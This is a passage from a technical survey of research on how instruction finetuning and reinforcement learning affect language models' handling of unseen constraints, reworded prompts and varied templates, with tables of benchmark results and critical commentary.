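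The improvement since 2025 may not all be generalisation. A model that scores 83% on IFBench can satisfy most of its constraints, including many that seemed very hard in 2025, but they may not have been new to the model. The constraints and the programs that check them have been public since the paper came out, so a developer could have trained on them or on close imitations.

### How new were the constraints?

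Even in the 2025 experiment, some of the IFBench constraints were not entirely new to the retrained Tülu model. One constraint appears in almost the same words in the published lists for IFTrain and IFBench. It requires a given keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence. Several others are close relatives:

| Training constraint (IFTrain) | Test constraint (IFBench) |
|---|---|
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
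| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords one, two, three and five times |
| Copy a span of text located by character positions | Copy a span located by word positions |
| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than a set number of times |
| Repeat the request without change | Repeat the request with its first word changed |
| Start and end the response with the same word | End each paragraph with the word it started with |

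If the prompts are spread evenly over the 58 constraints, these seven make up about 12% of the benchmark. They could account for at most about 12 of the 19 points gained, and only if training took them from complete failure to complete success. Some of the gain almost certainly came from constraints without such close counterparts. Success on IFBench's format constraints, which include none of the seven, rose from 35.2% to 64.3%.

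Pyatkin and colleagues also trained on the 29 constraints from IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the constraints from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were included. Training on IFEval's constraints apparently helped mainly with those same constraints.

Another set of runs left out one whole category of constraints at a time. Omitting constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, and omitting those on upper and lower case or on format made little difference. The DPO version already did well on case and format, so the small difference does not necessarily show that models learn to handle them from training on other things.

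| Category | Before RLVR | After RLVR on all categories | Effect of omitting it on overall IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6% | 89.3% | Among the largest |
| Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% | Among the largest |
| Upper and lower case | 82.9% | 92.0% | Small |
| Format | 94.2% | 99.2% | Small |

Omitting a category affected the overall score most when the model had the most left to learn in that category. We would expect this even if training on one category did not improve performance on another, so the runs are weak evidence of transfer. Scores on the omitted category itself would be more informative than the overall score.

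### Transfer to other types of constraint

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report results by type of constraint in *VERIF*. They trained two models by reinforcement learning on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model judged those on content and style. One of the models, a version of Tülu 3 that had previously had only supervised finetuning, improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval.

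IFEval divides its constraints into nine types, several of which are not among the five in the training set. The model improved on most types, though more on those it had trained on. It did not improve on constraints about how a response starts or ends. Peng and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that the training generalises to unseen constraint types.

The types may overlap despite their separate labels. A language model wrote many of the training constraints by describing existing responses, and a constraint labelled "style" or "format" could, for instance, have concerned capital letters. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3's developers had also generated data specifically for following precise instructions. So an "unseen" type may have been missing only from the last stage of training.

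Reinforcement learning may also have made the models more reliable at things they could already do. Before training, Peng and colleagues drew 64 responses to each IFEval prompt and counted a success if any of them was right. The score was more than 20% higher than with a single response. The models could therefore already answer many prompts correctly but usually did not, so better results on an untrained type need not mean that a model has learnt a new skill.

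Training on many checkable constraints can also teach a model to neglect the rest of the instruction. Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, which rewards a response for meeting the constraints even if the response doesn't do the task. They trained another copy on LIFT-Train, their own set of document-drafting tasks, which also rewards the right content.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
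|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, close to the gain that Pyatkin and colleagues found with Tülu. But scores fell slightly on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, whose criteria also cover the content of a response. During training, the median response to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses consisted of little more than the required words. Constraints such as never repeating a word are easier to satisfy in very short responses, so some of the improvement on IFBench could come from doing less of what the user asked for.

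LIFT-Train did not have this side effect. It raised the score on its own benchmark by almost 40 points, but raised the score on each of the other four by only about one point or less. For this model at least, learning to meet many varied requirements did not produce a general ability to meet new ones.

### How many different instructions a model needs

In *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) studied how generalisation depends on the variety of training instructions. Each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. The rule aa → bac, for example, replaces the first "aa" in a string with "bac", so "caaba" becomes "cbacba". They trained small models from scratch, so that pretraining could not help, and tested them on rules missing from the training data.

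The total stayed at one million examples while the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded with fewer than 1,000 examples per rule. A model can memorise each rule separately when there are few, but when there are thousands, it is simpler to apply whatever rule the instruction states.

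By the definitions used so far, a new rule is a pair of unseen arguments in a familiar template, "replace x with y". The paper describes it as an instruction with a new meaning, because the arguments determine what the model must do. Either way, the experiment does not test an entirely new kind of operation, such as reversing a string.

The kind of variety also mattered. In another experiment, every training rule searched for a string with one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc) or a block followed by its mirror image. The test rules had less repetition. Models trained on only one pattern did not generalise to the test rules when the training strings were highly repetitive. Mixing all three patterns helped, but only with enough rules. The models never generalised with 500 rules or fewer, and did much better with 5,000. A large number of rules is therefore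 not enough if they all share a feature that the test rules lack.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, using rules of algebra. Given the rule a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model had to find a matching part of a longer expression, such as (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², and rewrite it. With 50,000 training examples in every run, accuracy on unseen rules rose from 44% with 10 training rules to 80% with 40. On more deeply nested expressions, it rose from 33% to 58%. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 do not carry over to pretrained models, which can start to generalise from far fewer rules.

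They also tested ordinary finetuning data. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 64.2% on programming tests after finetuning on 20,000 coding examples. When general instructions replaced 2,000 of the examples, it averaged 67.1%, slightly more than the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. With 5,000 replaced, the average fell to 64.5%. These differences are small for the tests used. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the model solved only about ten more with the best mixture than with the coding examples alone.

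The effect on IFEval was much larger. Mistral-7B averaged 25.3% after finetuning on 20,000 examples of mathematics, programming and logic, and did not improve with 80,000 (24.7%). When half of the 20,000 examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of more general instructions, it averaged 43.9%. But OpenOrca also resembles IFEval more than mathematics and programming do, so the gain may come as much from that similarity as from variety. The string experiments are better evidence for the effect of variety, because the researchers could increase the number of rules without choosing ones that resembled the test.

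## Why finetuning can tie a model to its training wording

The string-rewriting models learnt to apply whatever rule an instruction stated only after training on many different rules. A developer who always states a task in the same words offers no variety at all. Suppose the task's only template is t₀, with arguments a and correct responses y. Supervised finetuning then minimises

L = −E[log p(y | t₀, a)]

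where E is the average over the training examples. What matters to a user who words the task differently, with a template t, is p(y | t, a), and that quantity appears nowhere in the formula. Two models can therefore have exactly the same training loss and respond quite differently to t.

A model uses the same parameters for every instruction, so each training step on t₀ also changes its responses to t. The step probably helps with both wordings if pretraining gave them similar internal representations. It can also make the responses to t worse, for example when the two templates need conflicting changes to the same parameters, and the loss on t₀ does not show which has happened.

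Consider a poetry model that trains on just two templates, "Write a line about '…'" and "Write a line ending in '…'". The single word "ending" is enough to tell them apart, so the model could learn either of these rules:

- Put the argument last if the instruction asks for that.
- Put the argument last if the instruction contains the word "ending", and anywhere otherwise.

Both rules give correct responses to every training instruction. Suppose a user then types "Finish the line with 'rain'". A model that follows the second rule finds no "ending" in the instruction and treats 'rain' as a subject, so it writes something like "Rain fills the gutters by noon". The line is fluent, contains the argument and looks just like the training responses, but it ends in the wrong word. The model may well have learnt in pretraining that "finish with" and "end in" mean much the same, but finetuning never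 required it to use that knowledge.

### Cues that are enough in training

A wrong response can mean either that the model misread the instruction or that it failed at the task itself. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, distinguished between the two using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions, each with a correct next move. The training prompt always called the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. The test prompts used new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained which move each one stood for.

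| Model | Original names | New names | New names in the prompt, original names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama | 92% | 0% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers put the new names in the prompts but scored the answers by the old ones. The models solved almost as many puzzles as before, so they could still play but were ignoring the part of the prompt that named the moves. Early in finetuning, most answers used the names given in the prompt, but that share fell rapidly as training went on.

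The poetry model in the example had to use at least part of its template, because the word "ending" changed the task. The names of the moves never changed in the Sokoban models' training data, so those models could ignore the names completely without doing worse in training.

Renaming the moves changes the correct response, so it is not a paraphrase by the strict test. If the test prompts had only reworded the rules of Sokoban, a model that ignored the rules would have done as well as before, as some of the robot policies did. This kind of damage shows up only when the correct response starts to depend on a part of the prompt that was constant in training.

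### Damage to what the model learnt in pretraining

A model that relies on a cue may still have the knowledge it needs, but finetuning could also damage that knowledge. Kumar and colleagues made an influential version of this argument for image classifiers in 2022. Developers often finetune a classifier by adding a new, randomly initialised output layer to a pretrained network and training everything together. While the output layer is still poor, training compensates by also changing the network's internal features, but it changes them mainly for images like those in the training set. The output layer ends up fitted to the changed features and misclassifies other images, whose features have changed less.

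Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar argument when they suggest that narrow finetuning made T5 lose some of its earlier learning. However, Kumar's mechanism applies less directly to instruction finetuning, because developers usually keep the language model's pretrained output layer.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) provides some evidence from language models' internal features. Supervised finetuning quickly added highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features more gradually and largely preserved the base model's representations. Disabling a small set of features made the models trained by reinforcement learning perform worse, and amplifying the same features helped base models on unseen tasks. These features evidently matter for generalisation, but the results do not show that supervised finetuning destroys them.

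Finetuning may suppress an ability without destroying it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. Its IFEval score fell below the initial 64.2% after one pass through the data, but reached 68.9% after eight. Maths problems offer little practice with the kinds of constraints IFEval tests, so the model probably kept the ability throughout rather than relearning it. Its responses tended to be longest when its scores were lowest, which suggests that a temporary habit of writing at great length lowered the scores. InternLM2.5-20B did not recover, and its score fell from 51.1% to 46.9% after eight passes.

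Lin and colleagues tested a related idea by penalising their models for drifting too far from the pretrained model. When the prompt changed, models trained with this penalty did better than ordinarily finetuned ones, but varying the prompts in training helped more. Drift may therefore be part of the problem, but it is probably not the main cause of the Sokoban failures.

### Ability tied to one form of response

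A model can also understand a new instruction and still do badly because it has learnt to give good answers in only one form. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested this with 40 ordinary requests, mostly for explanations or advice, to which they added one of eight trivial bans, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". A language model compared each response with one written without the ban and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

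All seven instruction-tuned models lost comprehensiveness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the losses ranged from 17.4% for Mistral-7B to 48.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two ends of the reported range, 14% to 48%, come from different judges. The researchers also tested three base models.

| Model | All bans, instruction-tuned | All bans, base | Ban on "the", instruction-tuned | Ban on "the", base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
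| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | +7% | −50.7% | +5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | −8% | −24.2% | −23% |
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | −11% | −20.4% | −24% |

On average across the bans, the base models showed no systematic loss. But banning the word "the" lowered the scores of the Llama and Mistral base models about as much as those of their instruction-tuned versions, so finetuning cannot explain that part of the effect. The base models' unrestricted responses also scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. The evidence that instruction tuning creates the weakness is strong for Qwen and rather weak for Mistral.

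On a sample of requests, the restricted responses contained only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones, and ten human raters' assessments of the loss were similar to the language models' assessments. A two-step test showed that most of the models could do better. When Llama first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to obey the ban from the start. For Mistral the figures were 91% and 52%, and for Qwen 59% and 13%.

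Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches a model a few response forms, and that the model falls back on a minimal answer when an instruction forbids the usual form. In their most striking example, they told Qwen to leave out opening phrases such as "Certainly!", and its average response fell from 448 words to 113. Another possible explanation is that the models have learnt to associate extra constraints with short answers. A user who wants no preamble may well want brevity, and Goldstein and colleagues found that training on checkable constraints shortened responses drastically. The two-step test does not show which explanation is right, because its second step explicitly asked the model to stay comprehensive.

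The researchers could also predict the length of a response from the model's internal activations before the model wrote the first word. They take this as evidence that the model settles on a short answer in advance. But two thirds of the prompts in that test contained a ban, and the predictor may have just detected the ban. Such a predictor would do well on any model whose responses the ban shortened, and best on the models with the largest losses, which matches the researchers' results.

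For most of the bans, more than 90% of responses obeyed. A program that checked only for commas would have counted nearly all of these much poorer answers as successes.

### Models finetuned on a single task

Finetuning on one wording does not always tie a model to it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finetuned two pretrained models on one narrow task at a time. For poetry, all 571 training instructions used the template "Write a poem called …", but the finetuned models rarely answered other requests with a poem.

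They then gave the models the varied requests in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses the better of two responses. They compared each model with the same pretrained model finetuned on 1,030 varied instructions, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
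| School maths | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The finetuned models followed general instructions much better than the untuned ones, but still clearly worse than models trained on varied instructions. The exception was the models trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

The general ability must come largely from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on the responses from the varied set without showing them the instructions, and these models won about 43% of the time. Even before finetuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability still.

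How far a model kept to its training task depended on the instruction. The model trained on school maths used that dataset's style and notation when an instruction closely resembled its training problems. For most other requests, its answers showed no trace of the training except the dataset's usual ending, four hash signs and a number.

This has an awkward implication for paraphrases. An instruction far from the training wording gets the model's general ability, and the training wording itself gets the trained behaviour. A paraphrase near the boundary may be similar enough to set off the trained behaviour but lack the cue that steers it correctly. In a simplified model,

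success rate = g × h + (1 − g) × b

where g is how often the model falls back on its trained habit, h is how often that habit gives a correct response to the instruction, and b is how often its general ability does. Suppose that b is 60% and that the poetry model has learnt to look for the word "ending". The other values here are also hypothetical.

| Instruction | g | h | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
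| Write a line ending in 'rain' | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Finish the line with 'rain' | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| I need some verse, and its very last word has to be 'rain' | 10% | 20% | 56% |

The close paraphrase does worse than the distant one, and worse than the 60% expected from general ability alone. If the model had trained only on lines with a given last word, its habit would work for both paraphrases, and with h at 95% the close paraphrase would succeed 88% of the time. That would fit the reduced sensitivity of Choi's smaller models, and Sun and colleagues' finding that familiar instructions for the wrong task did about as well as new instructions for the right one.

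The dip near the boundary remains a prediction, because Hewitt and colleagues compared the style of the responses with the training data and did not measure whether responses to close paraphrases were correct. They advise developers to test a model finetuned on one task as thoroughly as a general chatbot, since it may behave like one.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

The basic argument also applies to reinforcement learning, since the objective rewards responses to t₀ and does not directly reward handling t. Even so, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reported a large difference between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.

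"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" compared further supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation, on a Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model that had already had some supervised finetuning. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The training prompt stated that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to navigate city streets, with compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text-only version and one with images.

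| Test with new rules | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score by 3 to 11 points, while more supervised finetuning lowered every score, in one case by almost 80 points. Much of the difference therefore comes from the drop in scores under supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning also depended on a suitable starting model. In the card game, it failed without initial supervised finetuning because the model's rambling responses could not earn rewards. When it started from a model that had already had too much supervised finetuning, it could not restore performance on the new rules.

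Lin and colleagues replied that fixed prompts cause the failure, not supervised finetuning itself. In Sokoban, they renamed the moves with four random words for each training example and stated the mapping in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also compared training on answers alone with training on answers that included written reasoning.

| Training | Sokoban, new names (Qwen / Llama) | Face cards all 5 (Qwen / Llama) | Face cards 11, 12, 13 (Qwen / Llama) |
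|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 0% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 88% / 88% | 71% / 64% | 7% / 6% |
| SFT, fixed prompts, with reasoning | 58% / 32% | 90% / 91% | 86% / 86% |
| SFT, varied prompts, with reasoning | 98% / 96% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% / 19% | 80% / 87% | 80% / 76% |

(The Sokoban figures are averages over three sets of new names.)

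The reply is convincing for Sokoban, where varied prompts raised success on new names from zero to 88%. When the researchers again counted only the original names as correct, success fell to zero, so the models were now using the names given in the prompt.

In the card game, by contrast, varied prompts without reasoning made almost no difference to the results in the last column, which uses Chu and colleagues' own test rule. For this test, Lin and colleagues' results therefore do not support their claim that varying the prompts resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Training with reasoning raised success to 86% even with fixed prompts. The test used numbers above 10, which did not appear in training, so practice at working through the arithmetic probably mattered more than varied instructions.

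The comparison with reinforcement learning also has weaknesses. The reasoning examples came from a model trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so the best supervised results depended indirectly on reinforcement learning. Llama trained with reinforcement learning is a weak baseline, since it solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves.

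Reinforcement learning can outscore supervised finetuning on the training instructions too, so a higher score on new instructions does not necessarily mean that it generalises better. In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat separately on each of several standard language tasks. The model averaged 84.8 with reinforcement learning and 78.5 with supervised finetuning on the same fixed prompts.

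Later tests mostly measure transfer from one task to others, so they are more relevant to the general dispute than to wording. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, more than supervised finetuning on one correct solution per problem did. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers gave supervised finetuning the same total, about 138,000 solutions, it did about as well, even though most of the solutions were wrong. It did even better on a mixture of solutions from two models, although 90% of that mixture came from the model trained by reinforcement learning.

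Some of the gap in the smaller experiments probably comes from answer format. After supervised finetuning on another model's solutions, Qwen scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a result that supports Chu and colleagues, and explains it in a similar way. A Llama model was trained on one task about predicting a model's own behaviour, then tested on a collection of other tasks. It did worse than before under all three training recipes that included supervised finetuning, and better under all three that used only reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that supervised finetuning fixed the model's responses in one format, while the other tasks required several.

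Ren and colleagues found that the result of supervised finetuning depends heavily on the responses in the training data. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the long worked solutions raised its IFEval score to 68.9%, and training it on only the final summary of each solution raised the score to 71.7%. Training it on lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath dataset reduced the score to 52.8%. All three runs used the same supervised objective, so the objective alone cannot explain why the NuminaMath run made the model worse at following instructions.

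## Training and deployment methods that reduce the gap

Supervised finetuning on a single template t₀ leaves the model's handling of every other template out of the loss, so the obvious remedy is to train on more templates. If the template t comes at random from a set T, the loss becomes

L = −E[log p(y | t, a)]

where the average now runs over the templates in T as well as the examples. A habit that works only for t₀ then produces errors in training. But wordings outside T are still missing from the formula, so only experiments can show whether the model handles them. Researchers have also varied the arguments and the tasks, added terms to the loss, and left the model as it is while rewriting what the user types.

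### More templates or more tasks

In an early test, finetuning on more templates per dataset did little to improve FLAN's performance on unseen types of task. Wei and colleagues had written ten templates for each dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one wording. To measure the effect of the templates, they finetuned the 137-billion-parameter model with 1, 4 or 10 per dataset, and with either one or up to four datasets from each of seven task clusters. They tested every version on three other clusters. Using more datasets per cluster improved the average result by almost 10%. Using more templates made little difference with one dataset per cluster, and none with four.

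Removing the instructions and training on bare inputs and outputs lowered the average over four held-out clusters from 55.2 to 37.3. Replacing the instruction with only the name of the task and dataset gave 46.6. The first template therefore raised the average substantially, while the other nine added almost nothing.

Wei and colleagues suggested that a model of this size does not easily overfit to a single task, but there are other possible explanations. Even with one template per dataset, four datasets from each of seven clusters supply more than twenty wordings. Up to three of the ten templates also reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one, so the ten were not all paraphrases. Finally, the test measured average scores on unseen tasks, so it would not show if extra templates mainly helped with new wordings of the trained tasks or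 with the wordings a model handles worst.

*PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tests prompt-agnostic finetuning (PAFT) on familiar tasks with unseen prompts. Ten language models wrote prompts for each task, and one in nine of these prompts was held out for testing. Finetuning uses a randomly chosen training prompt for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another random one. The paper compares this method with finetuning on a single prompt, using Llama-3-8B on reasoning and reading tasks.

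| Finetuning | Mean accuracy on unseen prompts | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| One prompt chosen by an optimiser (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.6% | 1.6 |

(The figures are averages over five test sets. PAFT's five standard deviations actually average 1.2, not the 1.6 in the paper.)

Training on many prompts made results on new wordings of familiar tasks better and more consistent. The test was fairly easy, though, because the same ten models wrote both the training and test prompts, which probably makes the unseen prompts more like the training ones than a user's own words would be.

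The paper also claims that finetuning with fixed prompts significantly undermines robustness, but its results don't support this. On all five test sets, finetuning on one human-written prompt raised the mean and reduced the spread compared with no finetuning. This agrees with Choi's finding that training on one wording made smaller models less sensitive to others. Finetuning on many prompts improved the results further.

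The benefit of extra wordings can also be modest. The robot policy π0 had already been finetuned on rephrased instructions when it succeeded in only 23% of attempts with ordinary people's requests. Watts and Cui estimate that this finetuning had raised its success rate on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%.

### How to mix the templates

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several training methods on the same data. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others from tasks not used in training, following T0's split. The four models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had been instruction-tuned before.

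The templates came from PromptSource, a public collection, and differed in wording, framing and the order of the answer options. In one test question, someone's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and there are two possible causes to choose from. One template for this question is worded as a request for the "best option", another as an exercise, and a third as a hesitant request for help.

Training proceeds in batches, and the model's parameters change once per batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik filled their batches of 256 examples in four ways:

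- *Single:* each dataset keeps one template throughout, as in ordinary finetuning.
- *All shuffled:* examples in all their wordings go into batches at random.
- *All in one batch:* every wording of an example goes into the same batch.
- *One at a time:* all the examples in a batch share one template, and the template changes between batches, much as in PAFT.

The scores below are Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the expected answer appears in the response in the same order. Each cell gives the average over all templates, followed by the score with the worst template for each dataset. The last two training methods, PPCL and CoIN, change the loss.

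| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning, four examples in the prompt | 0.457 / 0.296 | 0.192 / 0.056 | 0.660 / 0.469 | 0.375 / 0.211 |
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
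| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training on several templates, with one template per batch, raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. Training on a single template for five times as long brought the scores to only 0.242 and 0.354, so the extra training steps that come with using several templates do not explain the gain.

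Using one template per batch raised the average Rouge-L score by about 0.05 on each small model, but by less on the larger models: 0.019 on Qwen3-8B and 0.006 on Llama3.1-8B. It also lowered Llama3.1-8B's worst-template score from 0.519 to 0.493.

This partly reconciles these results with FLAN's. FLAN was far larger than any of these models, and its ablation measured only average scores, which changed much less than the worst scores did. The use of unseen tasks can't fully explain FLAN's result, because Sadrieh and Štefánik also used them and still found gains.

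The worst-template gain may come mainly from models learning to write answers in the expected form, and less from choosing the right answer more often. Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by rank accuracy, which checks only whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. By this measure, using one template per batch improved the worst-template result by 1.5 points on Llama3.2-1B and not at all on Qwen3-0.6B. They prefer Rouge-L because it scores what the model writes, and users do need a usable answer.

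A large gap between the best and worst wordings remained under every method, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40–57% of performance. The upper end seems to come from the single-template baseline. With the four models taken together, the gap divided by the average score is about 56% for single-template training and 40–47% for all the other finetuning methods.

### Do templates pull the model in different directions?

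To explain the differences between the batches, Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template while training the two Llama models with all wordings in one batch. A gradient contains one number per parameter, whose sign determines whether the update should raise or lower that parameter. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At least two templates had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one.

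The disagreement was strongest in the layers nearest the input, which fits the idea that surface wording causes it. Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that mixing templates in a batch forces the training algorithm to compromise between conflicting updates, and that using one template per batch avoids this.

The templates do conflict, but this probably explains little. The 57–64% figure includes every parameter on which at least two templates disagree. Five templates with random signs would conflict on about 94% of the parameters (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), so the actual templates agreed much more than they would by chance. Sadrieh and Štefánik also don't report how often different examples with the *same* template conflict, which would be the natural comparison.

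Separate batches don't remove the conflict either. With a small learning rate η, two successive updates from gradients g₁ and g₂ change the parameters by roughly −η(g₁ + g₂), so any opposing parts still cancel, only one step later. (This is exact only for the simplest training algorithm. The one used here also rescales each update.)

Putting all templates in one batch gave a slightly better worst-template score than using one template at a time on three of the four models. All-shuffled batches, which also mix templates, averaged 0.599 over the four models, the same as using one template at a time. Having several templates mattered much more than their arrangement.

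### Training on damaged instructions

Users also make typing errors and leave out words. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in a training set of 122,806 examples but left the responses intact. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed common words such as "the", or added misspellings. "Translate the sentence into French" might become "Translate sentence French". The table compares training on clean instructions with training on only damaged ones. In both cases, all the test instructions were damaged.

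| Model | MMLU (clean → damaged training) | BIG-Bench Hard (clean → damaged training) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.9% → 69.2% | 50.6% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% → 61.2% | 56.5% → 56.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.5% → 80.6% | 70.8% → 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.4% → 72.8% | 70.1% → 70.8% |

Most of the gains are under one point. The largest, for Qwen-2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, only partly restores the 54.9% that the model scored without finetuning. Each prompt also contained several worked examples, which would have shown the model what to do even when the instruction was garbled.

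The paper's results on GSM8K are hard to believe. The untuned Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy dropped from 79.9% to 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged, but was 42.7% when all of them were. All the other models show the same pattern, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. On tests with unaltered instructions, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as it did after normal training, or slightly better. They suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the input that comes with the instruction. If so, training on shuffled instructions could also teach a model to pay less attention to its instructions. Deleting words can also create a mismatch between an instruction and its training response, as when "ending" is removed from "Write a line ending in 'rain'".

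### Varying arguments and tasks

Developers can also train on a wider range of arguments. This improved the performance of Pyatkin and colleagues' models on IFEval, but the wider range included the test values, so the result is not evidence that a wider range helps with numbers outside it.

The evidence for adding tasks is stronger. Separately from adding datasets within clusters, Wei and colleagues added seven task clusters one at a time, and FLAN's average score on held-out tasks kept rising with no sign of levelling off. Only the sentiment analysis cluster added little. Reinforcement learning on varied constraints also improved results on unseen constraints.

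### Adding a term to the loss

Training on two wordings rewards a correct response to each of them separately. It does not directly reward the model for treating them alike. PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, adds a term that does:

L = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃JS(P, Q)

L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary finetuning losses for the original wording and a paraphrase, and P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token under each. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

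JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

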